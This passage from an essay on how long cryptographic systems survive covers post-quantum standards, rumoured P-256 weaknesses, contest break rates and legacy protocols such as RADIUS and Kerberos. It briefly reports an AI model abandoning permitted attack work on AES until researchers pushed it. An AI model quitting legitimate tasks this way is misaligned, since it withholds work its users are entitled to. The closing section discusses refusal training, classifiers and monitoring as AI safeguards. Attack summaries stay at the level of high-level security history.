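A $50,000 prize could not make up for this, because it attracts only people who already think they can break the system. Over eleven years of attention, SIKE had perhaps received only a few person-years of the kind of scrutiny that could have found the flaw.

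The break does not affect isogeny-based schemes that do not publish the extra points. Designers have since used Kani's theorem to speed up one of them, the signature scheme SQIsign.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

NIST's main post-quantum standards, published in 2024, are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Recovering an ML-KEM key amounts to solving a large set of linear equations in which every answer is slightly wrong. Exact equations would be easy to solve by elimination, but here elimination magnifies the small errors until the result is useless.

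An unstructured lattice scheme has to publish every coefficient of these equations. ML-KEM saves space by using square blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above, with some signs changed, so 256 numbers describe a block of 65,536. Cryptographers had long asked whether this regularity might help an attacker, but the best practical attacks did not use it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, developed with its AI models, that exploits it. For lattices with a fixed number of blocks, the work grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the block size, rather than exponentially. If the formula were simply n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while exponential growth of 2ⁿ would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

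The attack would actually take far more than 2⁶⁴ operations, because the formula leaves out enormous factors. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an independent group of cryptographers that had two weeks to study the results, estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Existing attacks need far less computation and are already impractical. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University joked that the new attack needed a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

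The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, whereas the attack improves on older attacks as n grows. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that the computation the attack needs rises exponentially with the number of blocks. He thought the danger to real systems might depend on whether someone could slow that growth.

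Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. Much like the 1993 result on MD5, the algorithm is the first published evidence of a weakness, with no practical break foreseeable. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed replacement was more likely to expose their data than the attack was.

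Anthropic also reported that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice schemes with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

### The weakness that nobody would name

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA warned of weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Neither the agencies nor the companies named an algorithm, but Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement of 5 December that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. That left mainly the older public-key systems, which depend on factoring or discrete logarithms.

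Dual_EC relied on the discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve, which is to find s given a point Q and its multiple sQ. On the curve P-256, which uses 256-bit numbers, the best established attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of 2²⁵⁶. P-256 and Curve25519, another curve of the same size, protect most of the web's key exchanges.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded within hours that elliptic curves of about 256 bits were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had told operators to check their systems for "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521", which include P-256 and Curve25519 (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The agency's list left out RSA but included pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. The NSA also now accepted combinations of ML-KEM with Curve25519, which it had previously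 discouraged, apparently because they were the quickest remedy. Valsorda inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be urgent without a machine to run it.

Ryan Hurst, a specialist in web certificates, read the same list "with less confidence". In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list would look the same with or without a new attack. He suspected a simpler motive: AI was getting better at mathematics, and the government knew how slowly it replaced its own equipment. He accepted that Valsorda might be right.

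Hurst's objection removes most of the value of the list as evidence. It does not explain the change of policy on combinations, though haste alone could. The reports that followed mostly favour Valsorda:

- On 3 December Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of weaker than expected. He did not know the details.
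- The same day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that its browser would stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) counts about one in four current web certificates as issued under such keys.
- Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, a post of 5 December, considers how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. Two days later, Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, described a rumoured attack whose work grows as the cube root of the size of the problem instead of the square root.

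Google probably did not reject the keys as routine cleanup, since a quarter of the web's certificates relied on them and it gave only three months' notice. But it did not say that it knew of an attack, and it may simply have been following the NSA, since the keys it recommended came from the agency's older list.

The cube-root rumour fits the advice surprisingly well. A cube-root attack would reduce the work of breaking P-256 from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, which lies between "wounded" and "broken" on Aumasson's scale. Breaking P-384 would still take 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as P-256 was supposed to require. If a step on the curve took as little computation as a Bitcoin hash, the Bitcoin network at its 2019 speed would get through 2⁸⁵ steps in about two and a half weeks. A step takes far more computation, so only the richest attackers could consider the attack. This would explain how the agencies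 could see a serious weakness but no "immediate and widespread threat".

The fit proves little, because anyone inventing a rumour could have started from the NSA's list. According to Soghoian, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that in late October researchers in Bochum had posted an algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem whose work grows more slowly than exponentially. This result points towards elliptic curves but does not settle the matter, because the slower growth alone does not show how much computation an attack would need at 256 bits.

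int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, noted on 4 December that no public paper explained what was wrong with the curve. By 7 December no government agency or AI company had named it. It is likely that P-256 has lost some of its strength, but outsiders cannot say how much.

### Should the search continue in the open?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, wrote in *Fortune* on 4 December that researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully but should not slow down. She argued that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If an adversary can find the same weakness, stopping the research only means that defenders learn of it later.

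Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, and wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also said they were restricting access to their findings and making it harder for customers to use their models to develop new attacks. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering a right to see important results first, and security clearances for researchers, which might bar some foreign cryptographers from reading their own results.

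OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role by saying that codebreaking is a huge matter of national security. The stronger argument for a pause is that users need years to replace a public-key system, and nobody can withdraw an attack once it is public. That is a good reason to delay publishing a method, but a weaker reason to stop looking for flaws, because others can still find them.

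The history of DES gives some idea of how long secrecy can hold back rivals. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years, but a rival then needed gifted specialists who happened to look in the right place. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

### Years, people and tools

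Designers often cite a scheme's age as evidence of its security because age is easy to measure. But age only limits how much scrutiny a scheme can have received, and the actual amount may be tiny. Rainbow's 17 years included long periods when few people worked on it. Neglect is a less plausible explanation for a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography. Cryptographers proposed it in 1985, and breaking it would have brought a researcher fame and a thief a great deal of money. If P-256 has lost a third of its bits of security, then even long scrutiny by many motivated attackers was not enough to rule out a major weakness.

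The number of attackers matters more than the number of years, provided the attackers know different things. A hundred people who all calculate how much computation the same search takes will add little to the work of the first ten. SIKE's reviewers needed someone who knew Kani's theorem, and WEP's design committee needed someone who knew that an attacker can adjust a CRC to match an altered message.

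New tools can make earlier scrutiny weaker evidence that a system is secure. Before 1981, a cryptographer could have studied the knapsack scheme diligently and missed Shamir's attack because it relied on Lenstra's method, which was not yet available. An AI model that can draw on results from every branch of mathematics is a much broader tool, and it weakens the argument that people would have found any flaw by now. HAWK had passed two years of expert review when one of Anthropic's models found its hidden symmetry.

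Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA recommended the post-quantum schemes, because they are newer and less studied than the systems they replace, and so might be more vulnerable to AI. Valsorda drew the opposite lesson from the lattice papers, because the AI companies had evidently attacked ML-KEM and ML-DSA with their best models and found nothing better than an impractical quantum algorithm. On that view, a few months of attack with the new tools may be better evidence of a scheme's security than decades of attack with the old ones.

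Valsorda's argument is persuasive only if the companies tried hard and published the worst of what they found. Users can also combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in real browsers alongside Curve25519, which would still have protected the recorded connections after SIKE was broken. In the combination that the NSA now accepts, the curve may be the part that fails, leaving ML-KEM to protect users.

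CIRG asked the AI companies to report which systems they had attacked, what they had tried, which systems had withstood the attacks and how much effort they had put into each. Cryptographers have rarely had this information for any scheme, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks. With it, a user could tell a system that has resisted a thousand hours of expert attack from one that nobody has tried to break.

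## How long does a break take, and how many designs survive?

The broken systems described so far lasted from under three years to about 26. Lifetimes in the table start in the year each system came into use, or the year its design appeared if nobody was using it yet. For MD5 and SHA-1, the practical break is the first full collision.

| System | Start | First published weakness | Practical break | Years to weakness | Years to break |
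|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma with plugboard | 1930 | None during service | 1932–33, in secret | – | 2.5 |
| DES | 1977 | 1975 | 1997 | −2 | 20 |
| A5/1 | 1991 | 1999 | 2010 | 8 | 19 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993 | 2004 | 1 | 12 |
| MIFARE Classic | 1994 | 2007 | 2008 | 13 | 14 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 10 | 22 |
| CSS | 1996 | 1999 | 1999 | 3 | 3 |
| TEA1 | 1996–97 | 2023 | 2023 | 26 | 26 |
| WEP | 1997 | 1995 | 2001 | −2 | 4 |
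| WPA2 | 2004 | 2017 | 2017 | 13 | 13 |
| SIKE | 2011 | 2022 | 2022 | 11 | 11 |

The median time to a practical break is 13 years. A system's owner may care more about the time between the first warning and the practical break. That was 22 years for DES, 12 for SHA-1, 11 each for MD5 and A5/1, six for WEP, and a few months for MIFARE Classic. For CSS, TEA1, WPA2 and SIKE, both came in the same year. Two of those four had public designs, so publishing a design does not guarantee an early warning.

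### Moving the dates

Many of these dates depend on what counts as a break. MD5 lasted 16 years rather than 12 if the break is dated to the forged certificate authority of 2008. If a cipher counts as broken once a government could afford the attack, DES was broken in the year it was adopted, when Diffie and Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine to crack it.

The answer also depends on which systems are counted. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange, ianG was waiting to hear which "big-name algorithm" anyone had broken in living memory, and somebody suggested the A5 family. In *Which big-name ciphers have been broken in living memory?*, ianG (2014) agreed that A5 was broken, guessing 1997 as the date, but said it was not a big name. If broken ciphers can be excluded in this way, the count can stay at zero however many are broken.

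How many hash functions survive depends on the type of attack. Electric Coin Co.'s *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*, written by Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn in 2017, lists 21 hash functions. Attackers could find collisions for nine of them, but could find an input to match a given hash for only one, Snefru, designed in 1990. The nine with collisions all date from before 2000, and none of the nine functions designed since then had been broken. Wilcox-O'Hearn thought that people might have learned how to build secure hash functions in the late 1990s, or that the field was in a 17-year lull.

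### Breaks that nobody announced

The published date of a break is too late if an attacker found it earlier and kept it secret. Enigma was broken while it was still in use, but the public did not learn this until the 1970s. In 1995 the NSA replaced the hash function now called SHA-0 with SHA-1, saying that SHA-0 had a flaw but not describing it. Outside researchers took about ten more years to produce a SHA-0 collision.

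*Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) cites an analysis of the Flame spyware that found it "not unreasonable to assume" that Flame's makers had their MD5 attack before academics published theirs. TEA1's designers knew about its 32-bit limit from the beginning, so for them and anyone they told, the time to a break was zero years rather than 26. The time until a public break is therefore only an upper limit on how long a system kept out its most capable attackers.

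### How many contest entries fall?

Open contests offer the best available count of all designs, sound and broken. NIST publishes every entry it accepts, invites attacks, and cuts the field in stages:

| Contest | Submitted | Accepted | Second stage | Third stage | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1998–2000 | 21 | 15 | 5 | – | 1 |
| SHA-3, 2008–2012 | 64 | 51 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Post-quantum, from 2017 | 82 | 69 | 26 | 15 | 4, then 1 more |

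These cuts overstate how many designs failed on security. *Status Report on the First Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (Regenscheid, Perlner and colleagues, 2009) explains that NIST rejected the first 13 SHA-3 entries as incomplete or improper, without considering their security. NIST later dropped designs that were too slow. In the AES contest, it rated Serpent's security margin "high" and Rijndael's "adequate", then chose Rijndael, which was faster.

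Counting actual failures requires a record of attacks, and ECRYPT's public catalogue, *The SHA-3 Zoo*, kept one for the SHA-3 entries. By January 2013 it listed an attack on at least one of NIST's main requirements for 27 of the 37 designs eliminated in the first round, but for only two of the 14 that had advanced, JH and CubeHash. In total, that is 29 of 51 designs, or 57%.

But many of those attacks were too slow to run, and ECRYPT declined to call any entry broken, leaving that judgment to NIST. NIST wanted people to keep attacking candidates that were "wounded, but not clearly broken". The two lists of hash functions also disagree about JH. ECRYPT records an attack on it that Wilcox-O'Hearn's table leaves out, presumably because he multiplies an attack's computation by its memory before comparing the result with brute force.

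A stricter count comes from Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, a set of tests for AI models. They collected 183 entries from four NIST contests: the three above and one for ciphers that run on small devices. They left out the winners, apart from AES. They then looked for published attacks that somebody could actually run:

| How far the entry got | Entries | Practical break known | Share |
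|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in the first or second round | 154 | 46 | 30% |
| Later rounds or finals | 29 | 1 | 3% |

SIKE is the exception. The count of breaks excludes Rainbow, which NIST dropped, because Beullens's weekend attack worked on the second-round version but not on the larger finalist. Including Rainbow would double the break rate for later rounds to 7%. That rate is low partly because a break gave NIST good reason to eliminate a design in an earlier round.

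A design can pass the first round of a contest, or even win, and still be broken later. *A Survey on Code-Based Cryptography* (2022) marks LEDAcrypt as broken, although it had reached the second round of the post-quantum contest. F-FCSR was one of eight stream ciphers chosen in eSTREAM, a European contest that ended in 2008. The organisers removed it five months later, after researchers broke it using 13 megabytes of its output.

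Bernstein, who has designed several widely used ciphers and entered some of these contests, worked out what such late breaks imply for a winner. Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publicly breaks a proposal within M months. If the organisers pick a winner at random from the designs still standing after 36 months, the chance that it is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) ÷ (1 − p(36))

where p(∞) is the chance that it ever breaks. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposals, 100 fall within three years and another ten later. The winner is then breakable with a probability of at least 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1%. Cryptographers worry about events with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, Bernstein remarks, but not obviously about this one.

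He invented his numbers and says someone should collect real ones. His only real data point is that five of the 15 AES entries were broken within 12 months. He also suspects contests make matters worse by rewarding speed, because a designer can make a cipher faster by cutting its safety margin. This is plausible, but the winners so far do not confirm it, since no one has published a practical break of AES, SHA-3 or NIST's post-quantum standards.

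### AES, SHA-2 and RSA

AES has been a standard for 25 years. Attacks on versions with fewer rounds show how quickly each added round strengthens it. The best attack takes about 2¹⁶ operations on five rounds and about 2⁴⁰ on six. Seven rounds took about 2⁹⁹ until Anthropic's model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster. AES-128 has ten rounds, which leaves it a thinner margin than some rivals. Fluri and colleagues list attacks on only seven of ChaCha's 20 rounds. PRESENT, a cipher for small devices, has a thinner margin than AES-128, since the best attack reaches 29 of its 31 rounds.

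NIST and the designers of Rijndael, the cipher standardized as AES, said that it was not vulnerable to timing attacks, but researchers later recovered keys by measuring how long software took to encrypt. Adding rounds to the cipher would not have prevented this.

SHA-2, the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256, also dates from 2001. After Wang's attack on SHA-1, cryptographers worried that SHA-2 would be next, and NIST held the SHA-3 contest partly to have a replacement. No such attack came, and when Wilcox-O'Hearn reviewed SHA-256 in 2017, he found none of any kind that beat brute force, which would take 2¹²⁸ operations to find a collision.

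RSA is nearly 50 years old, but its users have had to keep lengthening their keys. The 129-digit key of 1977 was broken after 17 years, which would look like a failure in the table at the start of this section. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far, in September 2026, has 896 bits, far below the usual minimum of 2,048 for keys. In November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the rumours were false, but the unnamed weaknesses disclosed days later leave some doubt.

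### Famous failures and neglected designs

Omitting AES, SHA-256 and RSA from the table makes systems look shorter-lived than they are. All three are still unbroken, and adding them at their current ages, 25 years for AES and SHA-256 and 49 for RSA, raises the median time to a practical break from 13 years to 16.5. If the table included a dozen unbroken systems, fewer than half of its entries would have failed, and the median could not yet be calculated. Because the median depends on which systems are included, it is a poor guide to how long any other system will last.

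Estimates based on the most successful systems have the opposite bias. In the mailing-list thread *BLAKE2*, one contributor thought it prudent to assume that no hash function would last more than about 15 years. After subtracting three years for public testing, the contributor estimated a practical lifetime of about 12 years for a hash function and 22 for a block cipher. Someone objected that SHA-0 had lasted about a month. The reply was that there are "tons of failed proposals" and the estimate covered only "the best of the best". SHA-256 has already lasted ten years longer than the assumed 15-year limit.

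Many designs that look sound have had few attackers. Bernstein argues that a limited number of people are able and willing to attack ciphers in public, and that each contest gives them dozens of new targets. He quotes a complaint from the AES contest that the work on all five finalists had been "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM spent on DES. Designs that leave a contest early get even less attention, because breaking a rejected cipher earns little credit.

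A strong reputation can also discourage attackers. Anthropic reports that when its researchers first asked a model to attack AES, the model gave up, writing that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. It found an attack only after the researchers repeatedly told it to continue.

### Is AI shortening the interval?

AI has clearly made it easier to look for weaknesses. The attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person supervising the model was not an expert in that kind of mathematics. Leiden University, which had helped to design HAWK, acknowledged the weakness that August in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that by October the designers had confirmed the finding and withdrawn HAWK from NIST's process. Anthropic's model also broke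 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ operations.

For the benchmark, Fluri and colleagues tested five models on 49 schemes with known practical breaks, and the models broke between 65% and 86% of them. Some of these breaks may have come from memory, since the attacks were already published, but the researchers found that many of the models' attacks differed from the published ones.

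The researchers could find no published practical attack on any of the other 142 schemes, which makes those results more informative. Each model broke the full-strength versions of between six and 12 of them. Two models independently found the same way to recover the full 128-bit key of the cipher SpoC with only two queries. Some of the other breaks exploited gaps in a specification rather than a flaw in the mathematics. Even so, one model on a modest budget broke up to 8% of these designs, which suggests that a fair number of them had survived because they had received little scrutiny.

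HAWK's 60 hours cover only the search for the attack, whereas the intervals in the first table also include the years when nobody was looking in the right place. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that new designs now fail sooner. Measured like the intervals in the table, HAWK lasted at least the two years it was under review. Without any AI, attackers broke a third of the AES entries within one year and many of the SHA-3 entries within months.

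Anthropic also chose its own targets and published its strongest results. It has not said how many ciphers its models failed to break, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the systems people use. Its results on well-studied functions were much weaker, with gains of less than tenfold against SHA-1 and the stream cipher Salsa20.

Checking an attack may become the slowest step. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. An attack that can actually be run, like the ones on HAWK and LEA, is much easier to check.

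Even a sharp rise in breaks would be hard to interpret. Models may be working through decades of neglected designs, which would produce a burst of failures and then a decline. Designers can also run the same models on a new scheme before they publish it, so future schemes might last longer. The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 would be the most important evidence so far, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not said exactly when they found them, so nobody can calculate the interval.

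## Why do broken systems stay in use?

Broken systems stay in use after an attack is published because someone usually still depends on them, and often someone else would have to pay to replace them. The first full MD5 collisions appeared in 2004, but some network equipment still relied on MD5 in 2024, when researchers used collisions to log in to it without knowing a password.

### MD5 in network logins

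Routers, company Wi-Fi networks and internet providers use a protocol called RADIUS to ask a central server whether to let a user in. It dates from 1991 and became an internet standard in 1997, the year after Dobbertin's warning about MD5. The server replies with an acceptance or a rejection. To show that the reply is genuine, it attaches an MD5 hash, computed from the reply followed by a secret that it shares with the router.

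An attacker who doesn't know the secret can't compute that hash. But a collision survives any ending that both messages share, so he doesn't need to know the secret:

MD5(rejection ‖ C ‖ secret) = MD5(acceptance ‖ C′ ‖ secret)

In July 2024 a team that included Nadia Heninger and Marc Stevens turned this into an attack called Blast-RADIUS. The attacker must be on the network between the router and the server. He tries to log in with any password, intercepts the router's request and predicts the rejection it will receive. He then computes a chosen-prefix collision and puts C into a field of the request that the server has to copy into its reply. When the rejection arrives, he replaces it with the acceptance and keeps the rejection's hash.

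The team needed three to six minutes for each collision, while most devices wait only 30 to 60 seconds for a reply. They expected that an attacker with better hardware could finish in time.

RADIUS had included a remedy since 2000, an optional field protected by HMAC, which MD5 collisions do not break. But a router that required this field would reject every reply from a server that didn't send it, and one network may contain equipment from many manufacturers. Owners also couldn't switch to a better hash function, because the designers had built MD5 into the packet format.

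### RC4 in Windows

On a Windows network, the Kerberos protocol lets people log in once and then use many services. A central server gives the user a "ticket" for each service, encrypted with a key derived from the service account's password. Microsoft used RC4 to encrypt these tickets in Windows 2000. It added AES in 2008 but kept RC4 for older machines.

In 2014 the security researcher Tim Medin showed that any user could request a ticket for a service and then test guesses at the service's password on their own computer. RC4 tickets make this easier because Windows creates their key by hashing the password once with MD4. For AES, Windows repeats a slower calculation 4,096 times, so each guess takes thousands of times as much work. The attack doesn't use the biases in RC4's keystream.

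In September 2025 US Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft. He wrote that hackers had exploited Microsoft's support for the RC4 cipher in a 2024 attack on Ascension, a hospital group, that exposed the data of 5.6 million people. Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1% of its customers' traffic, but that switching it off would break many of their systems. Even customers who didn't need RC4 could be at risk, because an attacker could request an RC4 ticket on a network where nobody else used one.

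Microsoft planned to stop using RC4 by default in three steps in 2026. The January updates would warn administrators about remaining uses of RC4, the April updates would make AES the default, and the July updates would end a temporary option to reverse that change. Administrators can still allow RC4 for a particular account, so under this schedule it would remain available 18 years after AES arrived.

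### Locks, meters and cars

Microsoft can send its customers an update, but the owner of a plastic card or an old phone has to replace it. London began issuing Oyster cards with a stronger chip at the end of 2009, less than two years after researchers broke the MIFARE Classic. But many Saflok hotel locks still used MIFARE Classic cards in March 2024, when researchers showed that they could open Saflok locks after reading any one card from the hotel. They had also found flaws in the lock maker's own encryption.

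About three million doors in 13,000 buildings had these locks. The manufacturer, Dormakaba, had known about the flaw since September 2022 and began repairs in November 2023, but it had updated or replaced only 36% of the locks by the time of the announcement. Staff had to visit every door, and each hotel also needed new cards and new front-desk software. Lifts and car parks that used the same cards sometimes needed changes too.

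Second-generation (2G) phone networks also remain in use because some cars and utility meters depend on them. From 2018 the European Union required new car models to call the emergency services automatically after a crash, and manufacturers met the rule with 2G and 3G equipment. In Britain, the National Audit Office estimated in 2023 that about seven million smart electricity and gas meters would need new communications hardware before the networks closed. British operators have agreed to close them by 2033, 42 years after GSM came into service.

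The remaining 2G networks also put people with modern phones at risk. Criminals use false base stations to force nearby phones onto 2G and send them fraudulent text messages. Android has let users turn 2G off since 2021, but most people have never heard of the setting.

### SHA-1's retirement

Standards bodies give owners time to plan, which also gives them permission to wait. The US government and the web industry withdrew SHA-1 in stages:

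| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Wang and her colleagues publish their attack |
| 2006 | NIST tells federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010 |
| 2011 | NIST allows new SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013 |
| January 2016 | Certification authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites |
| Early 2017 | The main browsers begin to refuse those certificates |
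| 2022 | NIST sets a final date for all remaining uses |
| 31 December 2030 | Federal agencies must have stopped using SHA-1 |

The final date is more than 25 years after the first published weakness and almost 14 years after the first collision. NIST set the earliest deadlines for the dangerous uses. The later dates cover uses such as HMAC, whose security does not depend on collision resistance, and give manufacturers time to get replacement products through government testing.

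Some owners missed the deadlines for replacing broken systems. In February 2016, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, let the certification authority Symantec issue nine new SHA-1 certificates for the payment company Worldpay because thousands of card terminals in shops could not accept anything newer. The shops would have lost card payments if Mozilla had refused.

### Is it ever sensible to keep a weak lock?

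If new locks would cost a hotel $100,000 and thieves with cloned cards take $4,000 of property a year, the locks would take 25 years to pay for themselves, and they might wear out first. On those figures, the owner would do better to hire a guard or accept the losses.

Hardware can also make a weak key the safer choice. The security developer Matthew Garrett makes this point in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) about the security chips in which many computers store the keys that identify them. Most chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256, the elliptic curve that came under suspicion in December 2026. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, an attacker would extract the key instead. Switching to a stronger key stored on an ordinary disk would then reduce security,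 because the key would be easier to steal.

This reasoning is sound, but the owner needs to know what an attack costs, and Garrett admits he has no idea what one on P-256 would cost. The cost can also fall faster than the owner can replace the equipment, as it did for MD5 collisions.

The calculation also assumes that the person who pays for the new locks suffers the losses. In the hotel example, the guests lose most of the $4,000. In 2001, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, described the same problem with cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could usually put the loss on the customer, so they had less reason to be careful, and fraud grew.

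When broken cryptography stays in use, the losses often fall on people who did not choose to keep it. Microsoft avoided complaints about incompatibility by keeping RC4, while Ascension's patients lost their privacy. Owners of smart meters cannot replace the phone network their meters use, and the network's operator does not pay for the meters. The economic case for keeping a broken system is therefore strongest where the decision-maker bears the loss, as when a transport company loses fares because its travel card is broken, and weak where the losses fall on people who had no say.

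### Moving the deadlines in 2026

The move to post-quantum cryptography is a much larger replacement than any of these, and its deadlines are now getting earlier. The best-known change moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 and came before the NSA's December warning. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, applies only to civilian agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems. Agencies must switch these systems' key exchange by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031.

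Two days later, in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, White House budget director Vought (2026) gave agencies until 2035 for everything else and told them to prioritize replacing or closing systems that cannot support the new algorithms. Military and intelligence systems follow separate rules. Otto reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* gives 2035 as the deadline for all such systems to be quantum-resistant.

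Several companies moved faster:

| | Earlier target | Target in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority US civilian systems | 2035 | 2030 for key exchange, 2031 for signatures |
| Other US civilian systems | 2035 | 2035 |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 |

Cloudflare (2026) had set its 2029 target only in April. On 3 December it attributed the change to AI-accelerated research, which it said had made moving to post-quantum cryptography more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish their critical systems first. On 2 December, the three companies had joined five others, including Apple and Microsoft, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supported a faster move but set no shared date.

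The governments put key exchange first because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. The attacker can't go back and impersonate a website in a connection that has already ended. That order worked well for the original threat. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare now use post-quantum key exchange, but those connections still rely on older signatures to identify the website. Hurst points out that if an attack on today's elliptic curves works on ordinary computers, a forger doesn't have to wait for a quantum computer.

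This makes replacing certificates urgent. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, 102 days after Google announced the change. It will then show a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site whose certificate was issued under such a key. Chrome will still accept websites' own P-256 keys, although Google strongly advises owners to replace them. The stricter rule for authorities is reasonable because a forger with an authority's key could impersonate any site, not just one.

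Browsers refused SHA-1 almost 12 years after the first attack on it was published. Google can act so quickly now partly because Chrome updates itself and many websites renew their certificates automatically. Government systems have no comparable way to force a change. Hurst's example is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address directory. Federal agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but nearly 17 years later NIST's scans still find federal addresses without it.

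### Replaceable algorithms

These delays have led officials to ask for "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Vought told agencies to keep the choice of algorithm in a settings file, where an administrator can change it, instead of fixing it in the program. RADIUS lacks this agility, so its broken algorithm has been hard to replace. Hurst advises hardware buyers to ask, before they buy, how they would change the algorithm a device uses to check its own updates. If they would have to replace the circuit board, they can still choose another product.

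Owners of installed equipment may be able to add a stronger layer of security around it. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* describes one workaround that sends old devices' traffic through a tunnel with post-quantum encryption. This protects the traffic only inside the tunnel, so it is still exposed between the device and the tunnel's entrance.

But a system that supports several algorithms is open to downgrade attacks. Kerberos was flexible enough to add AES in 2008, but attackers kept requesting RC4. FREAK and Logjam exploited the same kind of flexibility in TLS. Vought therefore also told agencies to make sure they could configure devices to accept only approved algorithms.

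Adding a new algorithm is easier than removing the old one. Hurst explains that a device can be set up to trust a new authority's key well before the switch, which avoids disruption but gives no protection. If an attacker can forge certificates under the old key, every device that still trusts that key is exposed, even if it also trusts the new one. The exposure ends only when the owner removes the old key, which is also when any forgotten equipment stops working.

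Some designers avoid the problem by offering no choice of algorithms. WireGuard, a popular program for private network connections, supports a single set, so an attacker can't select a weaker one. Its key exchange uses Curve25519, which came under suspicion along with P-256. If that curve has to be replaced, WireGuard's developers will have to release an incompatible version, and the machines at both ends of every connection will have to switch together.

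## Should this record lower confidence in untested AI safeguards?

AI companies rely on safeguards much newer than the ciphers these companies are now replacing. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its conversations with separate programs called classifiers, monitor what it does and limit what it can reach. They also try to make the model aligned, meaning it does what its developers intend even when nobody is checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that systems earn trust by surviving attacks, but many of their own safeguards are too new to have earned much trust that way.

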